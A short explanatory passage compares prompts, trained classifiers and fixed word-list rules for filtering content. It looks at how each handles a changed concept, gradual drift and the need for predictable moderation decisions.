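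Prompts are easier to update than trained classifiers when the user knows how her concept has changed. Someone who decides that botanical gardens no longer count as gardening can add one sentence to a prompt, but with a trained classifier she would have to find and correct all her old labels. She also has to update her test examples, or the improved prompt will score worse. Gradual changes are harder to handle with a prompt because she may not notice them. One participant in the 2024 experiment preferred labels because a classifier that keeps learning from new ones can follow a preference the user has never put into words.

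Fixed rules are best when people need to know in advance what a filter will do. A moderator who has to justify removing someone's comment can point to the exact words that triggered the rule. But rules miss more, and they suit a short list of names or topics better than something like sarcasm. Putting the same word list into a prompt doesn't give the same guarantee, because the model may also remove comments that express a similar idea without using any of the words.
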